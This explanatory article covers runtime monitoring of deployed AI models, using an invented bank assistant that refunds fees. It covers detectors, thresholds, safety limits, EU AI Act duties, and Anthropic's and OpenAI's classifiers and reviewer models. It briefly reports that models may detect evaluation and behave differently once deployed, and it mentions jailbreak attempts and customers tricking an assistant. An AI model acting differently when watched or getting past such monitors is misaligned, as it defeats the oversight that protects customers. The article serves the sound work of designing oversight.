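# Monitoring deployed AI models against safety limits, and securing the monitoring

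## What runtime monitoring is and why testing before release is not enough

Runtime monitoring means checking what an AI model does while people are using it, against limits that the organisation running it has set beforehand, and stepping in when the model crosses one. "Runtime" is the period when a program serves its real users, as opposed to when engineers build and test it. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to what users type. Many of these models now also act through other software to look up accounts, send messages or move money.

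Companies monitored software long before they ran AI models, but mostly for speed, availability and error counts, which can look normal while a model goes wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, points out that a system may stay online and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety declines. The review calls these failures silent. For example, a polite, grammatical answer can be wrong without raising a software error.

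### The monitoring loop

Take an invented bank. Its assistant, a large language model inside the bank's app, gives a million responses a day. It answers questions about accounts, and it can refund fees by calling the bank's payment software. This model is the monitored model. The bank has set it a limit, meaning a bound on behaviour that the model should not cross: it may pay no refund that the bank's written refund policy forbids. Whatever the policy allows lies in the safe range. (How an organisation arrives at its limits is a separate question.)

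A customer asks a bank's AI assistant to refund a $35 overdraft fee and writes that someone at the branch promised it. The assistant drafts a friendly reply and prepares the refund. Before either goes out, the monitor copies the conversation, the draft and the prepared payment. A detector then scores this material with a single number, the signal, which here runs from 0 (almost certainly within the policy) to 1 (almost certainly outside it). The monitor compares the signal with the threshold, the value at which it raises an alarm, which the bank has set at 0.70. If the signal is 0.82, the system holds the refund, passes the case to an employee and tells the customer that a colleague will look into it. It then records the conversation, the signal, the threshold and the versions of the model and the detector, and later adds the employee's verdict.

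The limit, which applies to refunds, is easy to confuse with the threshold, which applies to the detector's score. If the bank moved the threshold to 0.90, its policy would still forbid the same refunds, but more of them would probably get past the detector.

Ideally, a group of human experts would review every output, as Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) write in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. At the bank, spending thirty seconds on each response would take more than 8,300 hours for a single day's traffic, which is the full working day of about a thousand people. The monitor therefore uses a number to approximate the unknown truth, and how well it works depends greatly on how good the approximation is. Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors on a small language model solving mathematics problems, allowing false alarms on roughly 30 per cent of correct solutions. Monitors that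 used a separate checking model caught over 90 per cent of the wrong solutions, while those that used only the probabilities the solving model had given its own words caught about half.

A detector is often a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes, such as "within policy" and "outside policy", and usually gives a probability with its answer. It can also be a reviewer model, a second language model that reads and judges the first one's work. Both read text. Other detectors read the monitored model's activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network computes between the input and the next word. Activations can carry information that doesn't appear in the text, but reading them requires access to the model's inner workings. A detector that does well on one model may do badly on another. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*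 defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and treats it as depending on both the monitor and the agent.

In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed in 2026, software does most of the observing, detecting and reporting in this loop, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding.

### Four outcomes of a check

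Each check ends with an alarm or without one, and the response was in truth either safe or unsafe. That gives four cases.

| | The response was unsafe | The response was safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor raised an alarm** | Correct detection: the system holds a forbidden refund | False alarm: a customer waits for a refund that the policy allows |
| **The monitor stayed silent** | Missed detection: the bank pays a forbidden refund | Correct silence: the refund goes through at once |

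Two rates summarise the table. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that the monitor flags, calculated from the right-hand column alone. The detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that it flags, calculated from the left-hand column alone. With a given detector, raising the bank's threshold lowers both rates. The bank can't work out from these rates alone what share of a day's alarms will be correct, because that also depends on how rare forbidden refunds are.

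A "case" needs a definition too. The alarm unit, the thing that counts as one chance of a false alarm, can be a response, a conversation or a whole task. Schirmer and colleagues count a whole sequence of steps as one unit. Their signal runs the other way from the bank's, with low values meaning danger, so they write the false-alarm risk as

P(s_t < λ for at least one step t | the sequence is safe),

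where s_t is the signal at step t and λ is the threshold. The words "at least one" matter. A conversation of twenty turns gives the monitor twenty occasions to be wrong, and a single slip flags the whole conversation. A false-alarm rate that looks tiny per response can therefore be uncomfortable per conversation.

In live use, nobody knows for certain which column a response belongs to. The bank learns about some false alarms because employees look at the flagged cases. It learns about missed detections only if someone looks for them or a customer complains.

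### Why tests before release cannot do this job

Even if the bank tests the assistant thoroughly before release, it can miss rare failures. One reason is that a language model normally picks each next piece of text at random, according to a set of probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose the assistant makes a forbidden refund once in 100,000 responses, and the bank tests it on 10,000 responses before launch. The chance of seeing at least one such refund in the test is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or a little under 10 per cent. After launch, at a million responses a day, the bank should expect about ten forbidden refunds daily.

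That calculation favors testing because it assumes that the test resembles real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They write that developers run most tests in controlled settings, which leave out the many ways people interact with a system in practice. The bank's testers will have written tidy questions about fees, but its customers paste in whole letters, change the subject halfway and come back an hour later, and a few try to trick the assistant. Rao and colleagues add that researchers have found models that can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently once deployed.

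The system also changes after the test. The model's supplier may replace it with a newer version. The bank's staff may rewrite the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) or connect a new tool that lets the assistant raise credit limits. Naveed and colleagues list changes to models, data pipelines, infrastructure and downstream applications as sources of unexpected interactions. People at NIST's workshops complained about keeping up with vendors who add features to AI products already in use.

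The bank should repeat its tests after every change, and this deals with much of the problem when the bank makes the change itself. Repeating tests does little about changes in what customers ask for, because those have no release date. Nor does it help with the rare failure in the calculation above, unless the test grows to something like the size of live traffic. The earlier review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring as an extension of testing into runtime, which seems right. A test can stop a bad model before it has harmed anyone, which monitoring by definition cannot, but monitoring finds real failures that the bank can add to its next test.

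### When to check, and how many outputs at once

The bank's monitor held the refund before anything reached the customer. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) describes a similar check that also replaces outputs that fail. The system estimates whether a desired pattern of behaviour will hold over a set number of future steps. If the estimate for a new output falls below a threshold, the system rejects that output and generates new ones until one passes. This adds a delay, which is probably worth accepting for a payment.

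A monitor can also work while the model is still writing. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) presents a monitor that runs alongside the model and judges each reasoning step as soon as it is complete. It returns a yes-or-no flag, the type of error, a confidence score between 0 and 1, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation. This can stop a bad answer before it is finished, but not always early. In the mathematics experiments of Schirmer and colleagues, the quickest monitors took about half of the steps to flag the wrong solutions they caught. If the app shows text as the model writes it, a customer would by then have read about half of a bad answer.

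Checks after the session can cover the whole conversation, and because no customer is waiting, the bank can use slower, more expensive detectors. These checks come too late to stop a refund, though they can lead to a correction. A sensible bank would use all three, checking anything that moves money before delivery and checking tone overnight.

All of these judge one output or one conversation at a time, but some problems show up only in a rate across many. For example, the assistant might normally grant 12 per cent of refund requests, and over a month the figure might rise to 19 per cent. Each refund may look defensible even though the assistant's overall behaviour has changed. To notice the change, the bank needs a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour to compare with. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes building one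 by running the same task many times under fixed conditions and estimating how the responses are distributed. The method uses only the responses, so it also works for a model that a company rents through a commercial interface. The paper's two experiments illustrate the method but do not establish how language models behave in general.

Rates have the opposite weakness. If one response in a million shows a customer somebody else's account, the day's average hardly moves.

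### What NIST found

The broadest official survey of how well organisations monitor deployed AI is AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026. The team, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with 23 papers and then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. The report gives totals of over 250 participants and about 200 outside experts, but the workshop figures add up to only 216 participants. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted participants' comments into themes. This work produced six categories of monitoring.

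| Category | What it asks | An example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does the assistant still apply the refund policy correctly? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do responses arrive on time, and do all servers keep logs? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do customers know that they are talking to a program? |
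| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Is someone manipulating the assistant into paying refunds? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and directives? | Do its answers about loans meet consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do customers end up deeper in debt? |

The categories that concern keeping a model within limits are functionality, security and compliance. Operational monitoring matters here only because nobody can check a response that the servers failed to log. A threshold on an assistant's outputs could not settle most of the questions about human factors and large-scale impacts.

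Overall, the report finds that best practices, validated methods and common terms for monitoring are still immature. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, labelled data to check outputs against, and guidance on what to do once a monitor has found an anomaly. One said that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Participants mostly wanted to know how to measure functionality, but for compliance they were still asking what to measure.

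This evidence covers what practitioners find hard, not how well their monitors work. It comes from workshop notes and from papers dated before July 2025, but a newer count is consistent with it. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. For generative AI, which includes the bank's assistant, the evidence is mostly practitioner literature and vendors' claims.

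There has been some progress on terminology. More than 400 people attended another NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, where topics still included consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. On 16 October, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary practices that define a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term covers significant actions, such as unauthorised financial transactions, that an AI agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but they can also apply to deployers.

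Under this definition, the bank has a control incident if the assistant starts paying out large forbidden refunds unprompted, but not if a customer has tricked it into paying them. The agencies treat an action that an attacker directs as instructed. The payment looks identical in both cases, so the bank can tell the cases apart only if its monitor has kept the conversation as well as the payment.

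## Deciding what must stay within which limits

The bank wrote its refund policy for employees, who can ask a colleague when a sentence is vague. Before a monitor can check the assistant, somebody has to turn the policy, and whatever else the bank cares about, into limits exact enough for a program to apply to a payment, a text or a month of traffic.

### Four kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a hard rule on an action, such as letting the assistant refund at most $200 at a time. The payment software has the exact amount, so a line of ordinary code can enforce the rule without a detector. Nothing a customer types can change the result, because the code checks only the amount. For the same reason, the code allows a $150 refund to someone who never paid a fee, or six refunds of $190 to the same person. It also blocks a $240 refund that the bank owes, so that customer has to wait for an employee.

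Other harms have no amount to limit, and for these the bank can ban a kind of content. For example, the assistant may not recommend particular investments or show one customer another's data. A single instance breaks the ban, so bans suit harms that the bank won't accept even occasionally. But two compliance officers could easily disagree about whether "Many people your age hold index funds" is information or a recommendation. The bank has to collect examples of both allowed and banned content, then rely on a detector that will sometimes misjudge them. If the bank draws the ban broadly to be safe, the assistant may stop explaining what an index fund is.

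A ceiling on an error rate allows some errors. Suppose the bank decides that at most 0.2 per cent of answers about its products may misstate a product's terms. This is reasonable for mistakes that are tolerable individually, and it lets the bank compare the assistant with its call-centre staff. But if 300,000 of the day's million responses describe products, the ceiling allows 600 wrong answers a day, and they could all concern the same product. If customers ask about one obscure savings account 500 times a day and the assistant gets it wrong every time, that adds only 0.17 percentage points to the overall rate, so the bank needs separate ceilings for separate products. The bank also has to estimate the rate from a sample. If the true error rate were 0.3 per cent, well above the ceiling, a random sample of 1,000 answers would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

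The bank can also set a band around the assistant's past behaviour. The assistant normally grants 12 per cent of refund requests, so the monitor could raise an alarm whenever the weekly share falls outside 10 to 14 per cent. (Control charts, which plot a figure against its usual range, are a more careful version of this.) The bank does not need to know the right share, and the band may reveal a fault that nobody thought to write a rule about. However, if the past behaviour was faulty, the band will include the fault as normal. Suppose the assistant has refused valid requests from customers with poor English since launch, and the correct share would have been 15 per cent. The monitor would raise no alarm while the fault lasted, but would raise one when engineers repaired it. The bank should therefore check a sample of the past decisions used to set the band against its policy before relying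 on it. Harmless changes, such as a new fee that many customers dispute, can also cause alarms.

For refunds, the bank would do best to put as much as it can into hard rules and use the band to catch whatever they miss.

### Writing a limit down

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, lists five things an organisation should specify for each condition it monitors: the assumption or constraint, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold or decision rule, the response and its deadline, and the authority that confirms or resolves the event. A bank could use the same list with little change. The entries below are invented.

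| | Refund cap | Investment advice | Misstated terms | Share of refunds granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Condition** | No single refund above $200 | No recommendation of a particular investment | At most 0.2% of product answers misstate the terms | The share stays near its baseline of 12% |
| **Signal and update rate** | Amount of the prepared payment, at every payment | Classifier's score, for every draft reply | Errors that employees find in 5,000 sampled answers, weekly | Requests granted over the past seven days, daily |
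| **Threshold or rule** | More than $200 | 0.60 or higher | Eight errors or more | Below 10% or above 14% |
| **Response and deadline** | Block the payment before any money moves | Withhold the draft and send a standard reply within two seconds | Find the cause and correct it within two working days | Review 200 decisions within one working day |
| **Person responsible** | Head of payments | Compliance officer on duty | Product manager | Head of customer service |

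For the refund cap, the signal is the quantity that the bank wants to limit, so the limit and the threshold are the same number. They differ in the other columns. The threshold of eight errors in 5,000 answers (0.16 per cent) is below the ceiling because the bank wants a warning before it is sure that the assistant has crossed the limit.

An organisation can easily leave out the deadline for responding to an anomaly. The survey points out that detecting an anomaly is ineffective if the response comes too late to intervene safely.

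The survey also calls for a statement of what happens when the monitor itself fails, although its list of five doesn't include one. Its examples of failure include stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts. The bank might write that if the classifier gives no score within two seconds, the assistant sends the standard reply. The $200 rule belongs inside the payment software, where it keeps working if the monitoring service goes down.

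The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough to show who is responsible. It wants to see a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, when they must step in, how issues are escalated, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

*AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes. It says teams should state the safety, legal and ethical guardrails at the start, and design the measurements before building anything. A project must meet set thresholds to move from a trial to a first product and then to full rollout. The paper calls these thresholds provisional, because only real use can show whether the application delivers its value. The bank's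 0.2 per cent limit is provisional in the same sense. A provisional limit is tempting to loosen each time the assistant crosses it, so someone outside the assistant's team should approve each change and record the reason.

### From a rule over time to a machine check

The refund cap lets through six refunds of $190, so the bank also limits each customer to $1,000 in refunds in 30 days. To apply this limit, the monitor needs the customer's history as well as the current payment.

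Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. Its basic operators include G ("always", from "globally"), F ("eventually", from "finally") and U ("until"). Take the rule that the assistant pays no refund until the customer has proved who they are:

(not pay) U verified.

The standard "until" also requires the second event to happen at some point, so a conversation in which a customer only asks about opening hours and never proves their identity would break the rule. Engineers avoid this with a weaker operator, usually written W, which accepts a conversation without verification as long as it contains no refund. The English sentence doesn't specify whether verification must eventually happen, so whoever writes the rule in formal notation has to decide.

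The $1,000 rule involves an amount, which basic temporal logic cannot express because its building blocks are simply true or false. Signal temporal logic adds comparisons of numbers that change over time. Let R_c(t) be the total refunds that customer c received in the 30 days up to time t. The rule is then

G (R_c(t) ≤ 1,000) for every customer c.

An ordinary program keeps R_c up to date from the bank's payment records. It adds each refund when the bank pays it and subtracts it once it is more than 30 days old. The logical formula then applies to the running total.

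The monitor can also calculate how much room is left:

margin = 1,000 − R_c(t).

For a customer who has received $850, the margin is $1,000 − $850 = $150. A negative margin would mean the bank had already broken the rule, so the monitor subtracts each prepared refund from the margin before the money moves. A refund of $120 leaves $30 and goes ahead. A refund of $180 would take the margin to −$30, so the system blocks it, even though it is below the $200 cap. If the oldest refund in the total was for $200, the margin rises from $150 to $350 on the day that refund drops out of the window.

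The formula is exact, but the bank can still get the check wrong. Suppose the same customer has two conversations open and the assistant prepares a $100 refund in each. Each check shows a margin of $150, so both payments go out and the total reaches $1,050, which is $50 over the limit. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the amount when it checks. It also has to count refunds that employees paid by hand and recognise when two accounts belong to one person. Even a perfect check of an "always" rule can only show that nobody has broken it so far.

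Payment records are reliable inputs, but a rule such as "the assistant never recommends an investment" depends on a classifier, which can make mistakes. Jönsson and colleagues point to Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic, which Tiger developed for autonomous systems and which lets a rule include probabilities. The bank could require that the probability of a recommendation stay below 5 per cent at every step. Their framework places this method at the highest level of monitoring maturity, which few organisations are likely to need at first. If the classifier's probabilities are wrong, the check can give the wrong result.

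### The operational design domain

All these limits assume that the assistant is doing the kind of work the bank tested it for. The operational design domain defines that work by setting out the conditions under which the organisation intends the system to operate. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to car safety, where it covers conditions such as weather, location and time of day for an automated vehicle. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since adapted it for machine-learning components in aircraft.

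The bank might define its assistant's domain as personal customers writing in English about fees and dollar accounts, with the refund tool connected and an employee on duty. "Customer service" would be too vague. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly rejects "indoor operation" as a description of a robot's domain because such labels omit the details that affect risk. The survey counts the system version, the tools and the supervision as part of the boundary. By that standard, a new tool for raising credit limits takes the assistant outside its domain until the bank has tested the assistant with that tool.

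The survey proposes checking these conditions each time the system requests an action, and then allowing, restricting, denying or escalating it. If a customer writes in Portuguese, the bank can pass the conversation to a person. When no employee is on duty, the assistant can keep answering questions but not pay refunds. The bank has to keep checking during the conversation because the customer may switch languages.

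A system can fail even when it is operating inside its domain. Dario and colleagues therefore distinguish domain monitoring from two other checks. Out-of-distribution monitoring looks for inputs that differ from the training data, while out-of-model-scope monitoring looks for inputs that the model will get wrong. They cite work by Guerin and colleagues showing that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error, because a model can handle a strange input correctly and fail on an ordinary one. This matters for a bank's assistant, which can give a wrong answer to a routine question about overdraft fees.

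It is also hard to turn a safety property of the whole system into a check on a learned model. Safety engineers traditionally begin with a property such as "the aircraft stays lined up with the runway" and check it using measured quantities like position and speed. Dario and colleagues study a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, and write that for a task like this there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network that could serve as an independent check. Defining the check in terms of the network's internal values doesn't help much either, because those values have no clear meaning for landing safety. And engineers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the task.

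Translating the conditions set for the aircraft into requirements for the image can close part of the gap. Cappi and colleagues, whose method Dario and colleagues describe, do this using the geometry that links the aircraft's position to where the runway should appear. A program can then check an image against those requirements.

The bank could start from the property "no customer loses money because the assistant misinformed them". Whether a customer loses money depends on what they do after the conversation, which the monitor never observes. Code can check some parts of the property by comparing a refund with the payment records and a quoted interest rate with the product database. But an answer can give the right rate and leave out the penalty for early withdrawal, and the bank needs a person or another learned model to judge the text and catch that. The bank should write down which parts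 of the property no check covers, or its staff will tend to assume that the monitor covers all of it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into law, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only answers questions and refunds fees probably falls outside this category, but the bank would have to reassess this if the assistant began deciding who gets a higher credit limit. The Act gives some duties to the provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and others to the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit assistant can be both provider and deployer.

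Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, so a bank with a credit system has to work out its own list. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. For example, a log might show that an employee released a held refund without showing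 whether the employee had seen the conversation. This is an interpretation of the law that no court has to accept, but the extra record would be useful anyway.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life and requires the provider to declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. This duty is separate from the duty to report serious incidents.

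The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* also requires the provider to monitor the system by collecting and analysing performance data over its lifetime, in proportion to the risk, and to follow a written plan. The original Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for a binding template for this plan. The amended article instead requires Commission guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

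Under Article 26, a bank that deploys an AI system fulfills its duty to monitor by complying with the internal governance rules that EU financial law already imposes on it. It keeps the logs with the documentation that financial law requires. A bank that is a provider may build the Article 72 plan into its existing systems if the result protects people equally well. Banks avoid a second set of procedures this way, but the quality of their monitoring depends on how well general governance rules work for a language model.

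### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, Articles 12, 15 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The new dates are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Late technical standards were among the reasons for the delay, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

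The date for Article 72 is less clear. The article is in a chapter that the postponement doesn't mention, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives this date for providers of AI in certain regulated products. But under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts today's systems from Article 72 as well. The Commission's schedule, the AI Act Service Desk's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, doesn't list post-market monitoring among the rules that started in August 2026. A bank planning a credit assistant can reasonably work towards December 2027, but it should get legal advice on Article 72 before then.

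### Who chooses the numbers

These four articles set only one figure for monitoring, the six months for keeping logs. They give no maximum error rate, false-alarm rate or sample size. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's purpose and the state of the art, but the provider still chooses the level. A bank that is both provider and deployer would choose its 0.2 per cent, declare it and then monitor itself against it. A regulator could at least compare the declared figure with the logs.

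Some lawyers and researchers want more guidance than this. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, sees a gap between the Act's monitoring duties and the methods available to carry them out, and calls for harmonised standards and clearer guidance on monitoring plans. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. Engineers would estimate an upper bound on an AI system's failure rate and compare it with the authority's limit.

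Separating the two steps is a good idea because how much harm to accept is a political and moral question that a testing team shouldn't settle alone. Levy and Perl's proposed measuring tool suits the bank less well. It makes many small random changes to an input, records how confident the model becomes in a wrong answer, and fits a normal distribution to those scores to estimate the chance of failure. They concede that the scores don't always follow that distribution, for example when language models read text with typing errors. The method also doesn't account for deliberate attacks.

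Aviation's number would also be difficult to adopt. One failure per billion responses would allow the bank's assistant a single failure in about 1,000 days, and employees could not read nearly enough responses to confirm that rate. The ceiling of 0.2 per cent allows 600 a day. Any authority choosing a figure between these would also have to define a failure and decide whether to count by response, conversation or customer.

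## Checking outputs and actions with rules, classifiers and reviewer models

The bank can check its assistant with ordinary code, a trained classifier or a second language model that reviews the assistant's work. Simple code costs almost nothing to run, while a reviewer model can cost as much as the assistant. It makes sense to start with code and see which problems it can catch.

### Rules on tool calls

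A language model can't move money directly. To refund a fee, the assistant writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives the values to use, such as the account, the fee and the amount. A separate program, which the bank's engineers control, reads this message and determines whether it goes to the payment software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files or executing financial transactions, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of the tools agents use, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

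Suppose the assistant proposes to refund a $35 overdraft fee. The program might run these checks in order:

1. The call names a permitted tool and contains every value the tool needs.
2. The account belongs to the customer who has logged in. The program takes the customer's identity from the login, so nothing in the conversation can change it.
3. The bank's ledger shows this fee on this account, and nobody has refunded it yet.
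4. The amount is no more than the fee and no more than $200.
5. The refund keeps the customer's 30-day total at or below $1,000.

If the call passes all five checks, the program sends the payment. If the ledger shows no such fee, the program refuses and returns a short reason so the assistant can explain the refusal to the customer. If the fee is genuine but the amount is above a cap, the program sends the case to an employee. The program should also refuse when the ledger doesn't respond, because otherwise an outage would disable the check.

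The third check stops refunds to people who never paid a fee, which the $200 cap alone would allow. But the bank's policy also permits a refund where the bank has misled the customer, and no ledger entry records that. The bank could make the assistant attach a reason code to each refund, and the program could check that "bank error" is on the list of permitted codes. However, because the assistant chooses the code, the check would show only that it gave a permitted reason. A person or another model has to read the conversation to find out whether the reason was true.

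Rules can also block too many harmless actions. By default, OpenAI's Codex, an agent that writes and runs software, can only read files, edit them within a set area and run local commands there. Anything else needs the user's approval, unless someone has written an exception. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that the actions outside these limits are often mundane network calls or simple scripts. In their illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions fell outside the limits, and each would have interrupted someone. Frustrated users switched to a mode that enforced no rules. If a bank sent refunds to its employees for approval at a similar rate, about one in fourteen, they might start approving them without looking.

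More generally, Srikumar and Nguyen point out that constraints work only for failures that somebody has predicted. Many failures are easy to predict but hard to write a rule for.

### Classifiers that score text

To enforce its ban on recommending particular investments, the bank needs a classifier and examples to train it on. It will have few real examples before launch, and it can't wait for the assistant to break the ban thousands of times.

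Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dealt with this shortage by generating examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a written "constitution" that sets out harmful and permissible categories of content. Anthropic used it to generate large amounts of artificial training data, then added altered versions of the examples and large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When the rules change, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new data. The bank could do the same whenever it launches a fund, though artificial customer messages tend to be clearer than real ones.

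The simplest arrangement is to wait until the assistant has finished its draft and give the whole reply one score. The classifier then has all the text, but the customer has to wait. If the app shows text as the assistant writes it, the classifier has to work token by token, where a token is the word or part of a word that a language model produces in one step. After each token t, or each small batch of tokens, the classifier estimates

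s_t = P(the exchange breaks the ban | the question and the reply up to token t).

A reply that begins "Many people your age hold index funds" could continue "so you should buy one" or "but I can't advise you on whether to". The score should stay low during the opening and rise only if the reply goes on to recommend buying a fund. This is hard to train because the labels normally apply to whole exchanges. If half of the training replies with that opening end in a recommendation, ordinary training pushes the opening's score towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by giving very little weight in training to the tokens that look harmless.

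Scores for single tokens also jump around, and one jump can end a perfectly good answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a moving average, in which each new score shifts the previous average a little. With an invented weight of 0.2 for the newest score, the formula is

a_t = 0.2 s_t + 0.8 a_(t−1).

Suppose the average is 0.10, the bank's threshold is 0.60 and the next token scores 0.95. The average rises to 0.27, which raises no alarm, and it falls again if the following scores are low. If the scores stay at 0.95, the average rises to 0.41, 0.51 and then 0.602, which raises the alarm on the fourth token. The smoothing therefore delays the alarm by three tokens. This delay hardly matters for investment advice but might matter for another customer's account number, so the bank should hold back the last few words of the text or check for account numbers with an ordinary rule.

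A classifier also needs enough context. If a customer asks "Should I put my savings in your technology fund?" and the assistant replies "Yes, that would suit you well", the reply doesn't mention an investment and looks harmless without the question. Anthropic's original design used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the output together with the input that produced it. Their implementation used about 50 per cent more computing than the older pair because a larger model had to read the outputs.

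### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic built these classifiers to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reported that the first version needed 23.7 per cent more computing power and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant, would be about 19 in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. The extra computing was a bigger obstacle. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses AI agents to onboard thousands of new clients a day, where an overhead of over 20 per cent would add up quickly.

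The 2026 successor adds about 1 per cent. Anthropic ran it in a shadow deployment for a month from 1 December 2025, in which the classifiers scored live traffic without blocking any of it. They would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries, which at the bank's volume would be 500 refusals a day.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs. The computing figures take the older pair of classifiers as 100.

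| Design | Relative computing cost | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's design that uses the least compute saves a lot of it, but refuses slightly more harmless queries than the two designs above it in the table. The paper compares the new design's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in the original publication. This overstates the improvement, because a more recent build of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent.

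In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the final system, nobody found one method that got it to answer all eight test questions in detail close to what an unprotected model gives.

The bank shouldn't expect refusal rates this low for investment advice. Very few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents for innocent reasons, but a bank's customers routinely discuss savings and funds, and the banned sentences closely resemble the permitted ones.

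### Reviewer models

A classifier scores the kind of failure it was trained to detect, while a reviewer model follows written instructions. The bank can give the reviewer the refund policy, the conversation, the proposed payment and the customer's recent account history, and ask whether the policy permits the refund and why. If the conversation includes a claim such as "the branch promised it", the reviewer can look for a note from the branch. The bank can also change the instructions in an afternoon without collecting new training data.

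OpenAI uses a separate agent to review Codex actions that fall outside the fixed limits. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 such actions and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user was therefore interrupted three times, where the old arrangement would have caused 720 interruptions. However, the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused. Trębacz and colleagues claim only that the reviewer catches "many" of the actions that people would want stopped.

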